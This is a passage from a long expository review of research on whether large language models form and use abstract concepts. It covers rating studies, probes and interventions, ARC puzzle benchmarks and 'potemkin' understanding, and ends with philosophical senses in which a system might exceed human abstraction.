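I(X; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is. If eight animals fall into two categories of four, knowing the category cuts the possibilities from eight to four, which is one bit. Eight categories with one animal each would give three bits and no compression. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, so it is high when a category groups dissimilar items. The researchers set β, the weight on D, to 1.

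A lower score means a more efficient balance, and the groups formed from the models' vectors always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour compression, while people keep less efficient categories because these support flexible reasoning. But the comparison is biased towards the models. K-means forms groups whose items lie close to their centres, which is what a low D requires. People's categories don't come with vectors, so the researchers apparently had to measure their spread using the models' vectors too. Since people formed their categories for other purposes, those categories were almost bound to score higher. The score also had no clear relation to how well models did on a general test of knowledge.

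Distances also don't capture how some concepts include others, which is central to abstraction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that models represent a concept as a region defined by its attributes. "Eagle" might need all the attributes of "bird" plus hunting, so dropping an attribute gives a more general concept. Xiong reports evidence for this structure in models' vectors, including for words about events and thought. But GPT-4o, another language model, supplied the list of which things have which attributes, so the result doesn't show whether people's concepts have the same structure.

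### Consistency across tasks

If someone has a stable concept of a tortoise, different ways of asking about it should reveal the same concept. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. In an earlier study, Belgian students had listed the features of each in Dutch. American participants decided which of two things was more like a third, and another group rated the similarity of every pair. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map of the 30 concepts and measured how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by the distances on another.

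The human maps agreed closely, despite the different languages and tasks. In the three comparisons, one map explained 96%, 84% and 72% of the variation in the other. GPT-3's maps agreed much less. The map from its similarity ratings explained less than half the variation in either of its other two. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people have a stable core of concepts behind their answers, while a model may organise its concepts differently depending on the question.

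However, GPT-3's inconsistency came mainly from one task, rating similarity on a seven-point scale. The maps from its features and its three-way comparisons agreed at 72%, the same as the least consistent pair of human maps. Its similarity ratings were also a poor match for people's, so it may have been bad at giving numbers on that scale. The human maps combined answers from many people, which evens out individual mistakes, and much of the human agreement probably came from the obvious difference between tools and reptiles.

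It is unclear whether Suresh and colleagues' finding holds for newer models, because nobody seems to have repeated all three tasks on them. The closest evidence, the stability that Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3, suggests that it doesn't. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues changed the examples within one task and measured activations, while Suresh and colleagues changed the task and measured answers, so both results could be true of a model whose internal arrangement is stable but whose answers are inconsistent.

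### Colour without sight

People born blind can't perceive colour through any sense but hear others talk about it, which makes them a useful comparison for a model trained on text. *Making sense of sensory language* (Campbell and Bergelson, 2022) reviews research on people born blind or deaf as a way to study how anyone learns about what they can't perceive.

Blind people can learn surprisingly detailed facts about colour. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which blind adults knew which colours are similar, such as that red is closer to orange than to green. Models trained on text can also recover these similarities. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) reports that simple co-occurrence statistics reflect some of them and that language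 models reflect more.

Part of the information is indirect. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) used word vectors to predict which adjectives blind and sighted people associate with each colour. Vectors trained on fiction predicted these associations better than GPT-4 did. The vectors had learned them mainly from words that occur with both the colour and the adjective. For instance, a novel might never call red "angry", but it could use both words near "flushed" and "blazing".

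Blind people are less sure than sighted people of arbitrary facts about colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues report from this line of research that all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half the blind participants did. Blind people do much better when they can work out the answer. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that both blind and sighted people expect two stop signs to be more alike in colour than two cars. People can infer this if they know that a stop sign's colour is part of how it works.

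Hauptman and colleagues tested such inferences by asking 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and only one of each pair had a purpose that many colours would serve. Blind people's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's answers. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with both blind people's and sighted people's. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book. Blind participants explained that bright colours attract children, while sighted participants often mentioned books they owned.

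The researchers then looked only at the difference within each pair. GPT-4's differences correlated with blind people's (0.60), but not significantly with sighted people's (0.23). This is some evidence that GPT-4 and blind people draw on similar information, though 30 pairs is a small sample for comparing correlations.

Blind people and GPT-4 may still use information about colour differently. Blind people seem to reason from an object's purpose because they can't remember every colour they have heard mentioned. GPT-4 has much less need to do this, since it can report arbitrary facts that blind people often lack, such as that aardvarks are brown and axolotls pink. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it also understands what causes things to have the colours they do. Invented objects would make a better test, because no text would describe their colours.

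Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they tested as text-only and trained exclusively on text, but Xu, Peng and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a model that learned from images. A version that accepts only text might still have been trained on images. If it was, its agreement with people would be weaker evidence about what can be learned from text. The studies of blind people, Llama 3 and older word vectors don't have this problem.

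### Whether models have read the ratings

Many rating studies are public, so a model may have seen them in training and could repeat people's ratings without having inferred anything about the words. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared the models with other sets of ratings and mostly found similar results. But they chose those sets partly because they were public, so those may have been in the training data too. Some correlations also fell sharply. Gemini's for how exciting things are fell from 0.66 on the original ratings to 0.15 on the others, and PaLM's for pleasantness fell from 0.78 to 0.44. Memorising the original ratings could explain these drops, but so could differences between the two sets.

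The sensorimotor gap is better evidence against memorisation. The ratings for smell and leg movements are as public as those for pleasantness, so a model that had memorised the tables should have done well on both, but GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini did not. Memorisation might still have helped with particular scales, and newer models may have been trained on more of the data.

Memorised ratings can't as easily explain the results from Llama 3's activations. A model trained on a table of similarity ratings might repeat them when asked, but its representations of thousands of concepts wouldn't necessarily match those ratings. Llama 3 was probably trained on many similar dictionary definitions, though, so its success at naming concepts is less impressive than its agreement with people's judgments.

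Shani and colleagues found only a weak match between models and people's ratings, using data that weren't available in machine-readable form until they digitised them. The match may have been weak because the models couldn't have memorised the data. But the study also used a different method from other studies, so we can't tell whether the method or the data explains the result.

### Abstract words and abstract concepts

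Models match people least well on features involving the senses and the body, but this difference between features doesn't seem to carry over to a difference between concrete and abstract words. Xu, Peng and colleagues sorted words by concreteness, divided them into groups of 100, and found no credible evidence that a model's agreement with people depended on concreteness overall. For sensory ratings, the models may even have done better with concrete words. The reason could be partly statistical, because people give most abstract words low ratings for nearly every sense, which leaves little variation to predict.

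A gap in sensorimotor knowledge matters more for some concepts than for others. Taste, smell and the act of peeling are a large part of what people know about bananas, but sensory and motor experience is only a small part of what they know about justice. A model that lacked all sensorimotor features would therefore have a much poorer concept of a banana than a person has, but its concept of justice could be nearly complete.

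None of these studies shows that models hold abstract concepts such as justice in the way people do. People and models did rate the word "justice", but only for qualities such as how pleasant, large or exciting it is. "Freedom" might get almost the same ratings, and someone could rate justice exactly as other people do without knowing that it is unjust to punish an innocent person. The other comparisons with people mostly used animals, tools and other everyday things, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues name abstract concepts as a subject for further work. These methods are even less suited to exact number and proof, because understanding those concepts depends on working out what follows from what. A person who understands "prime" can work out whether 91 is prime, but no rating of the word, or of its similarity to "odd", would reveal that ability.

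## Whether models use abstractions in new cases

Under a stricter test than comparing ratings, a system holds an abstraction if it has an internal state that represents the abstraction, relies on that state, and applies the abstraction correctly in new cases, including those where superficial clues suggest a different answer. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to test the first two conditions and its behaviour to test the third.

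### Probes and interventions

Grammatical number shows how the first two parts work. Millière and Buckner explain how to test whether a model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because it represents the subject as plural. Researchers record the model's activations at one layer for sentences with singular or plural subjects. They train a probe to tell the two kinds apart using the activations from some of the sentences, then test it on the rest. If the probe usually classifies the rest correctly, the activations carry information about number.

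The model might still make no use of this information. A car's odometer carries information about how far the car has travelled, but the engine would run just as well without it. So researchers also intervene. Suppose that a probe has found a direction w, a vector of length 1, along which activations for plural subjects differ from those for singular ones. Researchers can remove that direction from an activation h:

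h′ = h − (h · w) w

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h · w = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along w, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, but is otherwise unchanged. If the model then gets verbs wrong but otherwise writes as well as before, it was relying on what the researchers removed. Lasri and colleagues used an intervention of this general kind and found that erasing number impaired agreement.

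Mistakes provide a further test, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably got the verb wrong because it misrepresented the subject as plural.

An intervention can also mislead, because it may push the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and the model's behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept. The most convincing interventions change the model's answer to a specific alternative that the researchers predicted, since merely disrupting the network would seldom produce that answer.

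### Variables inside the network

Algebra depends on variables, symbols such as x that can stand for anything. Understanding even a simple text requires something like a variable. To answer questions about "Ann has the key and Ben has the lamp", a reader must keep track of which object goes with which person, whatever the objects and whoever the people. Critics long argued that neural networks have nothing equivalent to variables, because they store patterns and don't manipulate symbols.

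Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Feng and Steinhardt found a mechanism that language models use to track which object belongs with which person. The model adds a vector to its activations for the person and for the object. This vector acts as a tag, marking the two as a pair without describing either. Wu and colleagues trained a network on artificial data and found that it had developed circuits for storing a variable's value and looking it up later.

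*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how the open model Llama3-70B learns a rule from examples. For example, if a list of nonsense syllables begins "ga ti ga, lo fe lo, mu da", the next syllable should be "mu", because the first and third syllables in each group are the same. Remembering which syllables occurred together doesn't help, since "mu" and "da" are new.

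The researchers identified three steps, each performed by a different set of attention heads, the attention mechanisms that work in parallel within a layer. In early layers, some heads replace each syllable with its role in the pattern, so that "mu" becomes something like A and "da" something like B. In the middle layers, other heads use the sequence of roles to predict that A comes next. In later layers, a third set finds the syllable that A currently stands for and produces "mu".

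*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention on a trained model that tested whether the early heads carry roles. The researchers copied activations from a text that followed one rule, such as ABA, into a text that followed another. Copying the output of just three heads in the first layer had the effect expected if they carried a syllable's role rather than the syllable itself.

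This is good evidence of abstraction in the sense of dropping detail, since the roles are the same whatever the syllables are. But the abstraction is very simple. Young children can pick up the relation "same as the first" from a few examples, and finding a mechanism for it doesn't show that models have similar mechanisms for "barrier" or "proof".

### Concepts a model can put into words

If a representation is abstract, it should also work across languages. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies that used probes and interventions to show that models' representations of grammar generalise from one language to another. More recent work extends this to word meanings and to the steps a model takes before it answers.

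Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a vector, averaged over a thousand texts, that makes the model more likely to say that word immediately or later. They could then see which words were strongly present in the activations halfway through the network, including words the model never wrote. They could also swap two words in an activation. If it contained a lot of "spider" and very little "ant", the swap reversed the two amounts and left the rest unchanged.

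One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the model's activations, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

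Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. The researchers compared the two swaps to check whether the "ant" vector simply contains some "6", in which case the model would not have reasoned from the animal to its legs.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether one representation could serve several purposes. They replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap led the model to give the right answer for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries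 and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its working representation of "three" may not correspond to the word.

The clearest evidence across languages came from asking a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English word "big" appeared in the model's activations along with the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the English words "big" and "bigger" in the activations with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". So its representation of the answer was not tied to the language of the conversation, though it seems closer to English than to Chinese.

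Models can also use information without relying on these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "adjective" also appeared in its activations when they asked which part of speech came next, but not when the model only had to supply an adjective where the grammar needed one. Similarly, most people can put adjectives in the right place long before they learn what an adjective is.

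These experiments satisfy the first two parts of the test for some everyday concepts, and partly satisfy the third, since the model used one representation to answer several different questions. However, the basic method finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, so it would find "justice" more easily than "restorative justice", and it can't directly find an abstraction that has no name.

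### Letter strings and invented words

Behavioural tests began with puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter designed in the 1980s. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people say ijkm, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did about as well as people on such puzzles and argued that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

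Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models were relying on their familiarity with the alphabet. As Science News reports, they set the same kind of puzzle with altered alphabets. In one, b and u change places, so the letter after t is b, and qrst should become qrsb. People still did well, but every GPT model tested did worse than with the normal alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles also require counting precisely through an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly, and that GPT-4 could solve them if allowed to write and run a program.

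Both sides are partly right. A model that needs a program to find the letter after t may still understand that it has to find the next letter. But people didn't need a program, so the models' ability was more fragile. The dispute concerns models from 2020 to 2023, which mostly answered immediately. Newer models usually work through a problem in writing first, so the old scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

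A model doesn't always need an abstract rule to succeed in a new case. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether the open model GPT-J would turn invented adjectives such as "cormasive" into nouns like "cormasivity" or like "cormasiveness". They compared its choices with those of two simpler programs, one that used rules extracted from existing words and one that compared each new adjective with stored words. Both programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well where English is regular, but the one that used stored words did better where English varies, as with adjectives ending in "-ive".

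GPT-J therefore seems to have extended these word forms by their similarity to words it already knew. A model can handle new cases this way without a representation that leaves out the details of the old ones. Linguists have long disagreed about how far people do the same, so this isn't clearly a difference between models and people. To test for abstraction, researchers need new cases for which stored examples are misleading.

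### Right answers from unintended rules

Grid puzzles are harder to solve by remembering examples. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019, each task has a few pairs of coloured grids. A solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) presents an easier set organised around concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept appears in several tasks, which makes it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one task. People did far better than the programs tested, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 also fell far short of people.

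Two years later the gap in accuracy had closed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other models that reason in writing before they answer. o3 got 77% right when the grids were written as digits, one for each colour, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

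In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that represented their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but it relies on arbitrary digits and doesn't use the objects' positions. It gave the wrong answer for the new grid, though in other puzzles such rules happened to give the right answer.

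When o3 could also run programs, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers couldn't classify the rules given with about another 19% of people's correct answers. People were more likely to mention objects and shapes, while models wrote more about cells, rows and values. The models' stated rules matched their answers over 90% of the time, so the rules are reasonable but indirect evidence of how the models solved the puzzles.

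The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because nobody looking at coloured shapes would sort them by digit, and people given a page of digits might also find odd patterns in them. Beger and colleagues accept this, but argue that a right answer doesn't show that a model used the intended abstraction. The results support this claim, whatever people would do with digits. An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, since a few examples always fit many rules, just as past sums fit both plus and quus. But someone who shares people's concepts will usually prefer the rule about top and bottom.

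Accuracy can also understate how well a model recognises abstractions. Given the puzzles as pictures, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time, even with the help of programs, but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often recognised the abstraction but failed to produce the right grid, much as some models wrote the correct formula for a sum and then miscalculated.

At least one later model also depends on the digits. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on public ARC puzzles with the digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "&". The model's accuracy fell substantially, although the puzzles were otherwise identical. They think training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the puzzles' usual format.

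### Applying one rule ten times

Repeated testing can expose a partial or accidental rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles no model could have seen in training. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten new grids to solve. They checked by hand that the examples were enough to work out each rule, and corrected the roughly 6% of puzzles that were ambiguous or inconsistent.

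The best of the eight pretrained models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. So in most puzzles, it had found something that worked on some grids but not others.

Careless slips can't easily explain this. If a model knew every rule and made random slips equally often in every puzzle, it would need to get about 86% of individual grids right to solve all ten grids in 23% of the puzzles, since 0.86¹⁰ is roughly 0.23. Qwen3.5-27B got far fewer right. Slips may be more common in some puzzles, perhaps because the grids are larger, but it seems likely that the model often had a rule that was only partly correct.

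The model did well when the rule depended on position, scoring 83% for "centre" and 73% for "above and below". It scored only 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". These are closer to pure relations, which people also find harder to learn from examples alone. The low score for sameness is surprising because Yang and colleagues found a mechanism for recognising repeated syllables. Evidently, a model can have a mechanism that detects a relation in strings of syllables and still fail to use that relation reliably in grids.

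Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the models' activations after the third example and measured how often the activations for two puzzles that shared a property were closer together than those for two that didn't, where chance would be 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73% for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, but only 65% at that layer for puzzles with the same intended concept, such as "inside and outside". When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations barely fell. So the model seems to represent what to do to an object largely independently of the particular grid. They haven't yet changed these activations to see whether the model uses them, so this result satisfies only the first part of the test.

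They also trained a tiny network, with about 18 million weights, on the puzzles themselves. With three examples of each rule, it got 18% of the new grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77% right and solved all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles, better than any of the pretrained models had done with three. So part of the difficulty is learning from so few examples, and helping people do that well is much of what abstractions are good for. The researchers judged three examples sufficient, but they didn't measure how consistently ordinary people would apply the rules. They tested only models that anyone can download, none of which was among the most capable of 2026.

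### Defining a concept without applying it

People who can define a concept can usually use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models often can't use concepts they define correctly. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

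"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing new examples and 40% of the time at editing existing ones. It was wrong about 28% of the time at recognising examples, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the error rate of guessing.

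Mancoridis and colleagues define a potemkin by contrast with people, assuming that a person who gave the right definition couldn't then fail in this way. That assumption seems too strong. Students often recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already paid for it, without noticing a real example. Some of the examples were also hard to classify. For the psychological biases, experts judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and competent people might disagree about many of those. Rhyme is also a special case because it depends on sound, which models learn about mostly from spelling and description. The most striking evidence is that a model rejected its own answer, since a person who could tell that the word didn't rhyme would normally have chosen another.

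All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still show a similar gap. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models on the 400 public training puzzles from ARC. As well as solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to use its rule in five others:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
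- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, they passed all five on only 1% to 8%. The models often contradicted a rule they had already written correctly as a program.

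Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time if its failures were unrelated (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Each test also began a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time, and most of the models had little time to reason. GPT-5.4 passed all five on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in a repeat run of the same tests, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

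The study also lacks a proper comparison with people. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual way, but they didn't test how many people could also write the program or work backwards. Many people who could easily solve a puzzle couldn't program its rule, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than the scores suggest. The results still show that solving a puzzle once is weak evidence that a model can use its rule for other purposes, which is much of what having an abstraction involves.

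### The ARC-AGI scores

The original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, was difficult for machines for five years. The best program in a 2024 competition scored about 54% on hidden puzzles. A version of o3 then reached 88% on another hidden set, and the leading models have since come close to a perfect score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, responded with harder ones. ARC-AGI-2 uses more complicated grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games that people can solve, all without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

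| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard harness) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features) |

The last two scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines a harness as the computer code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. A harness writes the prompts, processes the model's answers, runs any tools and keeps track of what has happened. This makes a great difference in a long game, because the model can only use information it is still given. The ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness treats every company's models alike, so it gives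 the fairer comparison. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's record of the game.

Even with a better record, the model still has to work out the rules, as a person playing an unfamiliar game with a notebook does. The higher score therefore suggests that the model could find most of the rules, and that some of its failures with the standard harness came from losing track of what it had learned. Similarly, English speakers kept from counting aloud or silently do worse at matching quantities but don't lose the concept of number. But the score measures the model and harness together, and a person can finish the games without such specially designed help.

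These scores show that models can find unfamiliar rules, but they don't fully rule out shortcuts. Hidden puzzles prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, but not from using shortcuts learned from thousands of similar puzzles. GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols shows that a model can depend on a test's format in this way. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't reveal which rules the model used, and the studies that examined this used easier puzzles and earlier models.

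Shortcuts are less likely to work in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who acts on a wrong rule will often find out when the game responds unexpectedly. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore the strongest behavioural evidence so far that a model can form an abstraction from new experience and use it. Researchers could rule out shortcuts by changing the games' colours and symbols, asking the model to explain the rules, and then having it use those rules for a goal other than winning.

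## What it would mean to exceed human abstraction

People designed the ARC-AGI-3 games and can work out their rules, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had gone beyond human abstraction. A system could go beyond it in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four senses of "exceed"

One way a model could exceed human abstraction is through breadth, by commanding more human concepts than any one person does. It might use "estoppel" as a lawyer does, "chirality" as a chemist does and "ergative" as a linguist does, though few people could use all three. To test for breadth, researchers could sample concepts from many fields and check whether the model applies each one to new cases as well as someone trained in that field. Asking for definitions wouldn't be enough, because models have often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it.

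Reliability means applying a human concept with fewer mistakes than the people who have it. Anyone who understands "prime" knows how to check whether 1,000,003 is prime, but most people would make a mistake in the long series of divisions, and a simple program would not. Researchers can test reliability by comparing error rates on new cases whose answers have been settled independently. This is easy for primes but hard for justice, because people disagree about the answers. Even then, researchers could at least check whether a system treats similar cases alike.

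A system could also form a concept that no person has had but that people could learn. The concept of an imaginary number was probably like this in 1500. To test for such a concept, researchers would have to search the written record for the same idea under other names, then teach the concept to people and see whether they can solve problems they couldn't solve before. The search can't rule out that someone had the idea without writing it down.

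Finally, a system could have an unlearnable concept, one that people could not learn however it was taught. The nearest examples come from other species, since no trainer could teach a dog what a prime number is. Nobody can give a human example, because anyone who understood the concept would show that people can learn it. To show that a concept is unlearnable, researchers would need evidence that the system's success depends on it, and then many failed attempts to teach it, though any failure might be due to poor teaching. They would also have to distinguish a concept people cannot learn from reasoning that is only too long to follow. Nobody could read a proof with a trillion steps, but every step might use only familiar concepts.

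Evidence that a model exceeds human abstraction in one of these ways is not evidence that it does so in another. A model with a broad range of concepts may have learned them all from people, so breadth doesn't imply novelty. A pocket calculator is more reliable at addition than any person but forms no new concepts. A program that plays only chess might form a new concept of chess strategy despite having no concepts outside chess, and researchers have searched for such concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero. If people then learn one of these concepts, it was new to them but not unlearnable.

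### Combining ideas and changing the rules

Most ideas build on older ones, so it is hard to say when a concept is new. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A model that rediscovered zero without having read about it would be impressive, but it would not have gone beyond human abstraction.

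Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when Shakespeare's Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a frayed sleeve. Exploration finds new ideas within a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own, mostly unstated, rules. Transformation changes or drops one of those rules. Chemists could not think of benzene as a ring while they assumed that organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms. Kekulé dropped that assumption, which opened up a branch of chemistry. Elsewhere, Boden calls ideas produced by transformation "impossibilist", because nobody could have generated them in the old space.

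Boden accepts that there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, since even a trivial change of rule makes something new possible. Some theorists treat transformation as exploration of a larger space, the space of possible rules. Boden replies that exploration keeps all the initial rules, while transformation changes at least one. This distinction is fair once we agree on the initial rules, but people rarely write them down, so two historians could disagree about whether the same discovery was exploration or transformation.

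In 2009, Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers, because they lacked the huge store of associations that people build over a lifetime. Language models now have such a store, so the remaining difficulty is judging which combinations are valuable.

It seems reasonable to count a combination of ideas as a new concept when it supports conclusions that its parts did not obviously support and applies to cases unlike the ones that prompted it. "Prime number" combines older ideas, but mathematicians treat primes as a kind of thing, prove theorems about them and find them in unexpected places. "Purple spoon" also combines two ideas, but without giving us a new concept in any interesting sense.

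A stricter standard would require that nobody could have expressed the concept in the old terms. Clatterbuck and Gentry (2025), in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, follow the philosopher Jacob Beck in calling concept learning "modest" if the learner's existing concepts can fully express the new one, and "radical" if they can't. Learning "prime" would then be modest for anyone who already understood division.

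### Zero, complex numbers and natural selection

The idea of zero began partly as exploration, since anyone who can subtract can ask what is left when three is taken from three. Babylonian scribes had a mark for an empty place in a numeral, but that mark wasn't a number that one could add or multiply. In 628, the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero. Accepting zero as a number was a transformation in Boden's sense, because people had to drop the assumption that a number is a count of things that are there.

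Complex numbers are a harder case. Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

This looked meaningless, because no number they recognised had a negative square. Yet the equation has an ordinary solution, x = 4. Rafael Bombelli showed in 1572 that the formula gives this answer if one treats √−1 as a number. The cube of 2 + √−1 is 2 + √−121, so the formula becomes (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1), which is 4.

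Bombelli dropped a basic rule about numbers, which makes this look like a clear transformation. But in the 1830s, William Rowan Hamilton defined complex numbers as pairs of ordinary numbers that multiply as follows:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

The pair (0, 1) multiplied by itself gives (−1, 0), so it serves as √−1. Everything in the definition was familiar long before Bombelli, so by the stricter standard complex numbers were only a modest addition. That standard leaves out much of what we admire in a discovery. Anyone who dismisses a machine's idea as a recombination because people can later define it in familiar terms would have to dismiss complex numbers too.

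Natural selection was even more obviously a combination. Farmers knew that offspring vary and resemble their parents, and that breeders can change a population by choosing which animals reproduce. Many people knew that more animals are born than survive. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace put these facts together and concluded that selection could happen without anyone selecting. This removed an assumption behind most earlier explanations of adaptation, and the resulting idea applies to bacteria as well as pigeons. Combining ideas can therefore transform a conceptual space, so the fact that a model works by combining what it has read doesn't settle whether it can form a new concept.

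### The case for fixed limits

Some philosophers have argued that our makeup limits which concepts we can have. Clatterbuck and Gentry set out the best-known argument, which comes from Jerry Fodor. In a shortened form, it has three premises:

1. To learn a concept is to confirm a hypothesis about what it means.
2. To confirm a hypothesis, a person must first be able to represent it.
3. If a person's existing concepts can't define the new one, she can't represent a hypothesis about what it means.

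It follows that nobody can learn a concept that their existing concepts can't define. Fodor also held that most concepts we express with a single simple word, such as "doorknob" or "electron", have no definitions. They must then be innate, or people must acquire them by some process other than learning. If he was right, a machine that started with different concepts might have some that no teacher could pass on to us.

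Colin McGinn reached a similar conclusion in 1989 by comparing species. Each kind of mind forms concepts in certain ways, which leave it unable to grasp some things. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't. McGinn thought it would be surprising if the series ended with us, and suggested that we may be unable to understand how the brain produces consciousness.

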